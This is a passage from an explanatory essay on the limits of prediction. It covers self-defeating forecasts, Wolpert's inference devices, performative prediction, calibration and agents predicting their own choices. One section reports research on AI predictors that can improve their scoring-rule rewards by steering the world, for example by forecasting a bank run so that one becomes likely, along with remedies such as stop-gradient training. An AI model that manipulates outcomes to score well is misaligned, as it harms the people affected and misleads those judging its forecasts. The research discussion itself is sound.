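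Chaitin's theorem rules out proving that a particular string is more complex than a certain limit, as Wolpert notes in passing. Faizal and colleagues also misapply this theorem, taking it to mean that every sufficiently complex statement is undecidable. But complex statements can be easy to prove. If S is a statement a million characters long with no pattern in it, "S or not S" is about as complex as S and has a one-line proof.

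The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, objects that the paper assumes what it sets out to prove, since nobody has ever measured a provably uncomputable quantity. She adds that one could instead treat the absence of such measurements as evidence that we do live in a simulation.

Khan's (2026) *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* defends the paper in the journal that published it. Faizal and his co-authors thank Khan in their acknowledgements. Khan calls the paper an important contribution and suggests that non-algorithmic understanding is a basic feature of nature, and that human insight is only a limited, local form of it. This would make the theory less centred on human minds, but it doesn't answer Redden or Hossenfelder. Khan cites undecidable problems in physics, as the original paper does, but no measurement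 whose result a computer could not have calculated.

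## Targets that do the opposite of what is predicted

The delay lemma limits only predictors that describe themselves. But a predictor can also fail on a separate target that is far simpler and slower than it is, if the target reacts to the prediction. Takács describes such a target in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, adapted from an example by the philosopher Richard Holton. A device has a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. The predictor knows all the laws of a deterministic universe, understands the device completely and has unlimited computing power. At 11:59 it must press a red or a blue button to predict which bulb will light. A simple circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the other bulb, so the prediction is wrong even though the predictor knew about the circuit from the start.

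### Deriving the contradiction

Even a single lamp can do the opposite of what is predicted. At 11:59 the predictor's screen shows its prediction for the lamp at noon, either "on" or "off". A sensor reads the screen, and at noon the lamp lights if the screen showed "off" and stays off if it showed "on". Let P be the prediction, R the sensor's reading and L the state of the lamp at noon, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

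1. The prediction is yes or no, so P is either 1 or 0.
2. It arrives in time, early enough for the lamp to react before noon.
3. It reaches the lamp, so R = P.
4. The lamp can always reverse what the sensor reads, so L = 1 − R.
5. From lines 3 and 4, L = 1 − P.
6. Suppose the prediction is correct. Then P = L.
7. From lines 5 and 6, P = 1 − P. So P is one half, which line 1 rules out.

The first four lines are the premises, and anyone with a light sensor and a switch can make them true. So we have to give up line 6, the supposition that the prediction is correct. Nothing contradictory happens in the room, where the lamp lights or stays dark and the screen is wrong either way. (The solution of one half is a reason to ask whether predictions stated as probabilities do better, but this screen can't show one.)

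Lewis and Richardson (1966) argue in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the predictor can't succeed by working out its answer and then showing the opposite, as people often suggest it should. However many times the predictor reverses its answer, the target does the opposite of the final prediction.

The predictor can know what will happen and still be unable to display a correct prediction. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) add a rule that the predictor shows 0 ("off") by default if it can't find a correct answer. It can then work out that its screen will show "off" and that the lamp will light. It has the right answer in its memory, but displaying that answer would make it wrong. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) adds that refusing to answer or choosing at random also counts as failing to predict.

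### The diagonal argument

Now suppose there are three predictors, and each has its own contrarian lamp. Lamp A does the opposite of what predictor A says about it, and likewise for B and C. Every predictor makes a prediction about every lamp:

| | Lamp A | Lamp B | Lamp C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | **on** | on | off |
| Predictor B | on | **off** | on |
| Predictor C | off | off | **off** |
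| What the lamps do | off | on | on |

The bottom row reverses the bold entries on the diagonal, so it differs from every predictor's row in at least one place. Adding a fourth predictor also adds a fourth lamp, so the new bottom row still differs from every predictor's row. Georg Cantor used this method in 1891 to prove that no list can contain every infinite sequence of two symbols. Legg's proof uses it to construct a sequence that a given predictor fails to predict. The same method appears in the standard proof about the halting problem, in which a program runs a supposed halting-detector on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts, and in Seth Lloyd's argument about predictors with limited time.

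In this table, each lamp has one predictor that gets it right. The diagonal argument proves that every predictor is wrong about at least one lamp, but not that all of them are wrong about the same lamp.

### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that every predictor fails on some question, even if nobody builds a machine like the one in the lamp example.

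He starts with the set of all histories of the universe that its laws allow, each covering all of time. An inference device is a pair of functions on this set. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in a given history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, yes or no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. A forecaster who considers a weather question at ten o'clock and answers it at eleven fits this description. So do measuring instruments and memories, because the definition doesn't specify when anything happens.

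Let F be any feature of the history that can take at least two values, such as whether the sky is cloudy or clear at noon. The device infers F if, for each possible value f, there is a setup x such that in every history where X = x, the conclusion is yes if F = f and no otherwise. So for each question "Is F equal to f?", some setup of the device must guarantee a correct answer.

In a follow-up, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) gives an example with just three possible histories:

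| History | Setup | Conclusion | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers "Is F equal to 1?" in both histories where that setup occurs. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where "no" is the correct answer to "Is F equal to 2?" So the device infers F, although with setup 2 it could hardly have been wrong. The definition is deliberately lenient and counts even answers that are right by accident. This makes the impossibility results stronger, since a device that fails a lenient test would also fail a stricter one.

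The first result is that every device has some yes-or-no feature it can't infer. One such feature is the device's own conclusion. To infer it, the device would have to answer the question "Is the conclusion no?" correctly, which requires a setup that makes the conclusion yes exactly when it is no. At least one history has that setup, and in that history neither yes nor no can meet the condition.

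Wolpert turns this apparent trick question about the device into a question about the future of the world. Let V be the set of all states at noon that the laws produce from eleven o'clock states in which the predictor is answering yes. Suppose that before eleven we ask the predictor whether the universe will be outside V at noon. If it answers yes, it is wrong, because the universe will be inside V. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because the universe will be outside V, provided that the laws never lead two different states to the same later state. Under such laws, the state of the world at noon always contains some trace of what the predictor said at eleven, and the contrarian lamp is an easily visible example.

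Wolpert considers whether Laplace's claim could be saved by adding a second demon to answer the question that the first cannot answer correctly, then a third, and finally an overseer that picks the right demon for each question. But the overseer and its demons together are also an inference device, so there is a question that they cannot answer correctly as a group. He concludes that, depending on how one reads Laplace, the claim was wrong, because even a deterministic universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicts its future. The theorem doesn't apply to an intellect outside the universe, which would not be an inference device in this sense.

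The proof holds even in a finite universe with simple laws, no chaos and no measurement errors. It holds however much computing power the device has, even if the device can solve the halting problem. It also holds if somebody writes the correct answer into the device's program, because the device still has to state a conclusion, and the question is about that conclusion.

### Two devices that try to infer each other

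Wolpert's second result is that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion.

He illustrates this with a rectangular grid. Each square contains a purple particle and a yellow particle, each with spin up or down. A history consists of one square and its two spins. The purple device's setup is the row, and its conclusion is the purple spin. The yellow device's setup is the column, and its conclusion is the yellow spin. To infer the yellow device, the purple device needs one row where the two spins agree in every square, so that its conclusion answers "Is yellow up?", and another where they are opposite in every square, so that it answers "Is yellow down?" Likewise, the yellow device needs an agreeing column and an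 opposite column to infer the purple device. The devices can't both infer each other, because the agreeing row would cross the opposite column in a square where the two spins would have to be both the same and opposite.

The general proof has the same structure.

1. If device 1 infers device 2, it has a setup that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂.
2. If device 2 infers device 1, it has a setup that guarantees Y₂ is the opposite of Y₁.
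3. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in at least one history.
4. In that history Y₁ equals Y₂ and is also the opposite of Y₂, which is impossible.

The theorem allows one of two distinguishable devices to infer the other, but they can't infer each other. In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest. Two devices that aren't distinguishable may be able to infer each other, since the combination of questions that causes the contradiction might never arise. But Wolpert also shows that no two devices, distinguishable or not, can infer each other under a stricter definition, in which a device must be able to force the other into any chosen setup and infer the conclusion that follows.

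### Whether contrarians are a problem for determinism

Philosophers call the problem posed by the contrarian the paradox of predictability, and have debated it mainly because it may bear on free will. In "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior" (1965), Michael Scriven used a version in which nobody reveals the prediction. A person determined to avoid prediction has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation, and then does something else. Scriven concluded that such a choice is unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows and whether or not physics is deterministic.

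Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough computing power at the same time. The predictor has to work out the avoider's calculation, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. For example, if each needs twice as many steps as the other has, a predictor with 1,000 steps can be avoided only by an avoider with 2,000, but the predictor would then need 4,000, and no pair of numbers is enough for both. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is correct. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess, and its failure shows only that it lacked computing power.

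Scriven could reply that the avoider may take as long as it likes. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then take as long as it likes too. If neither can finish before the other, both would calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson don't accept as possible even in principle. They conclude that Scriven gave no reason to think human choices are essentially unpredictable in a deterministic world.

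Their objection works against Scriven's avoider but not against the lamp, which doesn't have to repeat any calculation. The lamp only has to read one word from a screen, which takes the same small effort however long the predictor took to produce the word.

A predictor might still succeed by waiting until the lamp no longer has time to react. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an answer given a moment before the event is hardly a prediction. Their version requires the predictor to answer at a fixed time, early enough for the target to respond. They also allow the predictor unlimited information and computing power, so that its failure can't be due to a lack of either.

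Rummens and Cuypers explain the failure by distinguishing external from embedded predictability. If the universe is deterministic, its starting state U fixes both the prediction and the lamp's behaviour, so P = g(U) and L = h(U) for some functions g and h. A correct prediction also requires P = L, but the first two equations already fix P and L, and nothing guarantees that they are equal. An observer outside the universe can always set a separate prediction, P\*, equal to L, because the laws of the universe don't fix P\*. They conclude that determinism implies external predictability but not embedded predictability, because an embedded prediction is itself a physical event with effects. On their view, Scriven confused what the available information implies with what somebody inside the universe can announce.

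Counting equations shows only that a prediction may fail. Rummens and Cuypers accept this, and describe a "fatalist" target that always does what the prediction says. A predictor inside the universe can also succeed with the lamp if its answer doesn't reach the lamp. Rummens later conceded that external predictability is not very well defined, and that this is probably a good reason to drop the concept.

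Ismael asks why anyone expected determinism to provide a perfect predictor. Only the total state of the universe fixes its future, and no part of the universe can find out that state. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events settles what happens next, because a body not on the list could change the outcome. A predictor would also have to know that its list was complete. In special relativity, where no influence travels faster than light, tomorrow's events always depend partly on things too far away to have affected anything here today. Ismael concludes that the universe as a whole can be deterministic without a perfect predictor being possible inside it, and that people's ability to defy any prediction they hear is compatible with determinism.

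This explains why nothing inside the universe could predict everything, but the lamp example doesn't depend on it. If we seal the lamp and the predictor in a room that no outside influence can enter, the predictor can have all the information it needs and will still be wrong. Ismael also accepts that a predictor with complete information can fail, because its own prediction is one of the causes of the event.

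Victor Gijsbers explained the paradox differently in *The Paradox of Predictability*. According to Takács, he argued that it follows from Turing's theorem about the halting problem and is inseparable from the impossibility of self-prediction. On this view, every version of the paradox is a case of undecidability. Rummens replied that everything remains decidable in some clear examples. He accepted that Gijsbers had built a technically correct example in which undecidability is essential, but thought its conditions were too artificial to show much about how people respond to predictions.

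Rummens seems to be right about the lamp. A predictor with a default answer needs only a few steps to work out what its screen and the lamp will do, whereas the halting problem has no time limit. Both use the diagonal construction, which may be why they look like the same problem.

Takács sides with Gijsbers, arguing that once a prediction affects its target, the predictor and target form a single system, so the predictor is trying to predict itself. Takács concludes that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself, using the term in Karl Popper's special sense, which includes the claim that a predictor within the world could calculate every event in advance. The paradox refutes that claim but not ordinary determinism, since in every version of the example the laws fix exactly what the screen shows and what the lamp does. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, also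 rejects the use of the paradox to show that determinism leaves room for free will.

### A sealed envelope

Suppose the predictor writes its answer at 11:59 and seals it in an envelope until one o'clock. The prediction no longer reaches the lamp, so line 3 of the derivation is false. If the lamp stays off when the screen is blank, the predictor can write "off" and be right. Neither the lamp nor the predictor's abilities have changed.

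Sealing the prediction in an envelope gives less protection against a target with a computer. Scriven's avoider would try to calculate the prediction, and might succeed given enough time, as Lewis and Richardson's argument allows. Rummens adds that if a predictor acts on a secret prediction, the target may be able to infer it from those actions.

Sealing the envelope also doesn't help with the question behind Wolpert's first theorem. If somebody asks the predictor whether the word it puts in the envelope will be "no", it can't write a correct answer, even if nobody ever opens the envelope.

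### An unintended physical signal

Now suppose the envelope stays sealed, but the computer uses slightly more power when its answer is "on" and so warms the room. If the lamp's circuit contains a thermometer that can detect this warming, and lights the lamp only when the room stays cool, the contradiction returns. Line 3 only requires something in the lamp's past to depend on the prediction, whether or not the predictor meant to send a message. If the thermometer misreads the temperature one time in ten, the lamp will fail to reverse one prediction in ten, and only those predictions will come true.

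Rummens and Cuypers point out that gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range, so any physical calculation has some effect on its target. Complete isolation would require what Popper called a one-way membrane, which lets information out of the target without letting any influence in. But most such effects are harmless. Someone calculating Jupiter's orbit can ignore the computer's gravitational pull, because it is far too weak to matter and nothing on Jupiter responds to it by doing the opposite of what was predicted. Ismael likewise thinks such effects are negligible in predicting the tides but very disruptive in social life, where published election forecasts can change who votes and investors trade on one another's predictions.

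### A second predictor

Finally, suppose the screen stays connected to the lamp and a second computer, the watcher, is in the room. The watcher reads the screen at 11:59 and predicts that the lamp will do the opposite. It is right every time, as long as its answer doesn't reach the lamp. It needs no knowledge of physics and hardly any computing power, even though the first predictor failed with unlimited power. But if the watcher sends its answer to the first predictor, which then displays it, the lamp does the opposite of that answer too.

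Connecting the lamp to both computers wouldn't make both of them wrong. The watcher always predicts the opposite of what the first computer's screen shows, and the lamp must be either on or off, so one of the two is always right. But we can give the watcher its own lamp that does the opposite of whatever the watcher predicts. The watcher will always get that lamp wrong, though a third computer could predict it.

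The diagonal argument proves that no predictor is right about every target, but not that any single target makes every predictor wrong. Lewis and Richardson accepted the first claim but not the second. Wolpert proves that for any feature of a universe's history, some inference device infers it. But that device is a pair of mathematical functions, and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could build it.

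## Predictions that stay true after the target learns them

The contrarian lamp falsifies every prediction it receives, but most targets are less contrary. A shopkeeper who hears that prices will rise, for instance, may stock up early. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such responses would invalidate any economic forecast published with authority, because the forecast would change the economy it described (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*).

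If a forecaster knows how people will respond to its prediction, it may be able to announce a number that will still be correct after they respond.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Suppose the outcome is a single number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote or the probability that a lamp will light. The reaction function f gives the outcome f(x) when the predictor announces x. An announced prediction x is correct only if f(x) = x, which makes x a fixed point of f.

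A hypothetical candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so publishing a forecast x changes her share to f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x. A published forecast of 55% would be wrong because it would raise her share to 57.5%, but a forecast of 60% would be correct, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private forecasts, which nobody hears, from public forecasts, which can change events. They asked when a public forecast can still come true, using a market in which suppliers' price expectations depend on the published price forecast. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about elections, where a forecast may attract votes to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). Both papers showed that a correct public forecast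 exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps.

For a forecast of a single number between 0 and 1, the proof is short. If the predictor announces 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, so f(x) − x is at least zero at x = 0. If it announces 1, the outcome can't be higher, so f(x) − x is at most zero at x = 1. Since f is continuous, f(x) − x must equal zero at some x from 0 to 1, and a forecast of that x matches the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil, which can't cross a square from its left edge to its right edge without touching the diagonal or leaving the paper. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several numbers at once.

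Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction was making a correct private forecast in the first place. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics, including Henshel, thought continuous reactions so unrealistic that the theorem rarely applies. Votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share can't change continuously. This matters little if voters change their minds one at a time as the forecast rises, because some forecast will then be within about one vote of the truth. It matters much more if a million people all react when a forecast passes 50%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

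### Searching for the fixed point by simulation

A predictor that can simulate its target can find f(x) for any x by simulating what the target does after hearing x. But each simulation gives the reaction to only one forecast. The predictor can then use the simulated outcome as the new forecast and simulate again. The examples below show the results for four targets, starting from a forecast of 0.2, or from "no" for the yes-or-no target.

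| Target's reaction | Fixed point | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.575, … |
| f(x) = 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, … |
| Yes-or-no contrarian | none | no, yes, no, yes, … |
| 1 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | 0.2, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |

For the bandwagon voters in the top row, each round halves the forecast's distance to 0.6. The target in the second row has a fixed point at 0.5, but the forecasts jump back and forth across it forever unless the predictor starts there. Forecasts for the targets with no fixed point look much the same, so a predictor can't tell from the alternation alone whether a correct forecast exists.

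For a single number and a continuous f, bisection is a better method. The predictor first simulates the reaction to a forecast of 0.5. If the outcome is above 0.5, a fixed point lies in the upper half of the range, and if it is below, one lies in the lower half. Repeating this with the midpoint of the remaining range locates a fixed point to within a millionth after twenty simulations. For f(x) = 1 − x, the first simulation finds it. With the target that switches abruptly, the range also shrinks toward 0.5, but no forecast there is correct. The predictor has to finish all these simulations before the announcement is due, so it needs more spare speed than it would for a target that never hears the forecast.

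The predictor also has to know the reaction function f. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without any forecaster finding it. Suppose half the electorate ignores the polls, and 55% of that half vote for the candidate. Then f(x) = 0.425 + 0.25x, and the correct public forecast falls from 60% to about 56.7%.

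Palacio-Vera's own model gives less pessimistic results for some situations. In it, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after a forecast error. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If nearly everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle is getting people to believe the forecast. A fully believed forecast can then come true even where no correct private forecast was possible.

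### Retraining as a search method

Machine learning models are commonly retrained on the outcomes that follow their predictions. For example, a lender trains a model to predict who will repay, applicants change their behaviour to suit the model, and the lender retrains it on the new data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called predictions that influence their targets "performative" and worked out when this cycle converges. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that appear after its release, which makes it a fixed point of retraining.

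Their condition uses a number ρ, which grows as the data respond more strongly to the model. For a forecaster that announces one probability and tries to minimise its squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of f. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges on a unique stable model, and each round leaves at most ρ times the previous distance to it. The bandwagon voters have a ρ of 0.5, but f(x) = 1 − x has a ρ of 1, so the guarantee no longer holds.

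Halving the range works for a single number even when ρ is above 1, but a model may have millions of adjustable numbers. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding an approximately stable model is, in general, PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class and include finding equilibria in games. The result holds even if the data respond linearly to the model.

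Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without any unproven assumption about PPAD, that every algorithm that works by trying out models and retraining on the response needs exponentially many trials in the worst case. So an agent that can simulate its audience perfectly could know that a correct public forecast exists and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. These are worst cases, though, and real audiences may respond weakly enough for plain retraining to work.

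### Randomised forecasts and calibration

If no single forecast is a fixed point, the predictor can still try to be right on average. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, rain falls on about 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which may choose the weather to make the forecasts wrong. If the forecaster uses a deterministic rule, Nature can always find a sequence of wet and dry days on which it does badly. But a forecaster that can randomise can get as close to calibration as it likes, whatever Nature does.

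Foster later found a simple way to do this by randomising only between two neighbouring forecasts, such as 29.99% and 30.01%. The forecaster keeps a record for each forecast it has used. A forecast of 0% can only err by being too low, and one of 100% by being too high. So unless some forecast already has a good record, there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks one of these two at random. Rain would worsen the lower forecast's record if that one was picked, or improve the higher one's, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right odds, the expected harm and benefit cancel whether it rains or not.

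The forecaster's opponent, called Nature, may know the whole procedure. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe the usual opponent as one that adapts to everything the forecaster does but can't see the result of the forecaster's random draw. They prove that the calibration error of randomized strategies generally shrinks no faster than 1/√T over T forecasts, so cutting it to a tenth takes at least a hundred times as many forecasts.

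But the target of a revealed prediction sees the draw. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, show that calibration is then impossible to guarantee. Their opponent, like the abrupt target in the table, makes it rain when the announced chance is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Randomising doesn't help, because the opponent chooses after seeing the forecast. Foster and Vohra's result therefore applies only if the target has to commit to an outcome before it learns the forecast.

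Foster and Hart relax the test to smooth calibration, which pools forecasts that are close together. They prove that a forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration without randomness, even if the opponent always hears the forecast first. Against the opponent that switches at 50%, the forecaster can announce 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains every other day, and every forecast is close to 50%. Pooling can also hide large errors. In another of their examples, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Both forecasts are badly wrong, but together they cover 90 wet days out of 300, which is exactly 30%.

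If the target's reaction is continuous and never changes, most of a smoothly calibrated forecaster's predictions must be near fixed points. Running the forecaster is therefore a way to find fixed points, so in general it can't avoid the difficulty that Anagnostides and colleagues describe.

Even a forecaster who is calibrated in the ordinary sense may give little information about any particular day. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is right every time, while the other announces 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones.

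*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) extends these results to forecasts about individuals. It proves that a forecaster can learn to be calibrated from its past forecasts and their outcomes, even if it doesn't know the reaction function and the function isn't continuous. If calibration is enough, this largely answers Morgenstern and the critics of the continuity assumption.

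Perdomo then shows that it may be worth little. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise, so the target has no fixed point. A forecaster that picks at random between 50% and a number just above it will be right on average, and will pass any test that doesn't distinguish sharply between two nearly equal forecasts. But its forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens, and its average squared error (counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't) is about 0.25, close to the worst possible for this target. If it had announced 0% every time, the event would have happened only 1% of the time and the error would have been 0.01.

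### Choosing among several fixed points

That improvement comes from changing the target. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which the predictor fits the world as it is, from steering, in which it moves the world toward outcomes that are easier to predict. Steering can happen even if every forecast is correct, because a target may have several fixed points.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, so the probability of a run after a forecast x is

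f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Each of these forecasts would be correct if the newspaper printed it, but a run on the bank is nine times as likely after a forecast of 90% as after one of 10%. If the system repeatedly updates its forecast before publication, it ends up at 10% from any starting point below 60%, and at 90% from any starting point above 60%. A careless initial guess could therefore ruin the bank even though the published forecast is correct.

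A system that aims for a good score may do worse. Proper scoring rules, which are often used to reward forecasters, give the best expected score for reporting one's true beliefs. This works only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Most later work also relies on it.

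Squared error is a standard rule of this kind, with lower scores being better. If the forecast is x and the event's probability is f(x), the expected squared error is

(x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x)).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and the second how uncertain the event is. If the forecast doesn't influence the event, the second term is constant and the predictor scores best by forecasting honestly. A predictor that does influence the event can improve its score by making the event more certain, even if its forecast becomes somewhat less accurate. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post that preceded the paper, suggested that this might explain human overconfidence, since confidence can make success more likely.

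If an event's probability follows the earlier formula, 0.3 + 0.5x, the expected squared error simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1x, which is lowest at x = 1. The honest forecast of 60% has an expected error of 0.24. Announcing 100% lowers the error to 0.2, even though the event will then happen only 80% of the time. In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, and announcing it makes the probability of a run 94.6%.

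Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this defect for some reactions, including some with a single fixed point and a weak response to the forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They simulated 948 randomly generated reactions with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point, in straight-line distance between the lists of five probabilities.

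For yes-or-no events, they show that a special scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes, provided the reaction isn't too steep. But the rule has to penalise mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, perhaps millions of dollars near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. It also favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best forecast that close. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) likewise found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this within a model of yes-or-no forecasts.

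The alternative is to change how the predictor improves its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome's probabilities fixed while choosing the best forecast for them, then finding the probabilities that result from that forecast and repeating. If the forecasts converge, they converge to a fixed point, and the predictor isn't rewarded for making the world more predictable. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, apply the idea to training AI systems, using a step that treats the outcome as a constant even though it depends on the forecast. The fixed point the system reaches then depends on where it started, as with the bank.

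Researchers disagree about whether steering is a fault. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out that stable models can be far from the best available, and develop methods that count a model's effect on the data as part of its performance. Perdomo argues that a good social predictor has to steer. Oesterheld and colleagues, considering very capable AI systems, would prefer a predictor that ignores its own influence, or failing that, one that chooses good fixed points over bad ones.

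Steering makes sense if the score measures what people want, such as fewer illnesses or fewer students dropping out, but an accuracy score doesn't measure that. The 10% and 90% forecasts of a bank run are both correct, and both have an expected squared error of 0.09.

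## An agent that predicts its own choice

An agent that predicts its own choice both makes the forecast and reacts to it, whereas a newspaper that forecasts a bank run is separate from the readers who react. The agent learns each forecast as soon as it makes one, so it can't hide the forecast from itself, and it may change its mind before it acts.

### Simulating a decision in order to make it

Suppose an agent that cares only about money has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Before choosing, it runs a faithful simulation of itself making this choice, to see which bill the simulated agent takes. Because the simulation is faithful, the simulated agent also begins by simulating itself, as does the agent inside that simulation, and so on. No agent ever takes a bill, because each is waiting for the one inside it to choose.

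Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, but not that it halts. Wolpert's self-simulating computer halts because it needs only its own state at a fixed step, which its copy can reach without finishing. The agent with the two bills needs its copy's final answer, which depends on the next copy's, and so on without end.

A depth limit would stop the loop. The agent could simulate itself three levels deep and have the innermost agent pick a default. If every level copies the choice of the level inside it, the outer agent ends up with the default. If every level does the opposite, the result depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even. Neither result depends on the value of the bills. The innermost agent could instead compare the bills and take the larger one, but the outer agent could have done that itself without the delay of three simulations.

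To simulate its own deliberation faithfully, an agent has to go through that deliberation. By the time the simulation produces an answer, the agent has already weighed its reasons, so it has made the decision rather than predicted it. The delay lemma sets a similar limit on complete self-descriptions, and a theorem by Seth Lloyd addresses how long it takes to predict only the decision.

### Forecasts from habit

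An agent can easily predict its own choice if it doesn't try to simulate how it will choose. A woman who drank coffee on 95 of the last 100 mornings can put the chance of coffee tomorrow at about 95%. Her forecast is a coarse model based on a count of past choices. It doesn't simulate her deliberation, so it doesn't have to simulate itself. It will mislead her if her reasons change, for instance if a doctor tells her tonight to give up coffee. The forecast may also affect her choice, just as someone who expects to break a diet may give in sooner or throw out the biscuits.

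A rough self-model also has to describe the right agent. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues show what goes wrong when an agent forecasts its own later choices from other people's behaviour. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next, and a player who starts with a diamond but later chooses a heart always loses.

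Suppose a predictive model learns the game from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, because they must also happen to play two more diamonds. Two-thirds of the winners therefore start with a heart. An agent that uses the model to predict what a winner would do, and then does it, will start with a heart two times in three, even though it would have followed an opening diamond with two more and won. It is too cautious because it expects its later moves to be as random as those players' moves.

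More data from the same players wouldn't help, because the model is already right about them, but retraining it on the agent's own games does help. In this game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of an opening diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and his co-authors prove that, in the class of games they study, repeated retraining converges to the best strategy. As with the lender's model, retraining is a search for a fixed point, but here the agent that makes the prediction is also the one that reacts to it.

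### Popper and MacKay on complete self-knowledge

A forecast based on habit is only probable. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Karl Popper and the brain scientist Donald MacKay asked whether an agent with complete physical information could predict its own choice with certainty.

Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that no calculating machine can fully predict its own future, even if classical physics is true. The London Review of Books' review of *The Open Universe*, his later book on the subject, calls this a reasonable argument against Laplace. Popper argued partly that a machine can't hold complete, current information about itself. He also drew on Gödel's work on unprovable statements, as Takács notes. Popper asked the machine to predict whether it could later answer a question about the consistency of its own information.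 But a designer could make the machine print an error message in reply to all such questions, and the machine could easily predict that. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine foreseeing its ordinary choices.

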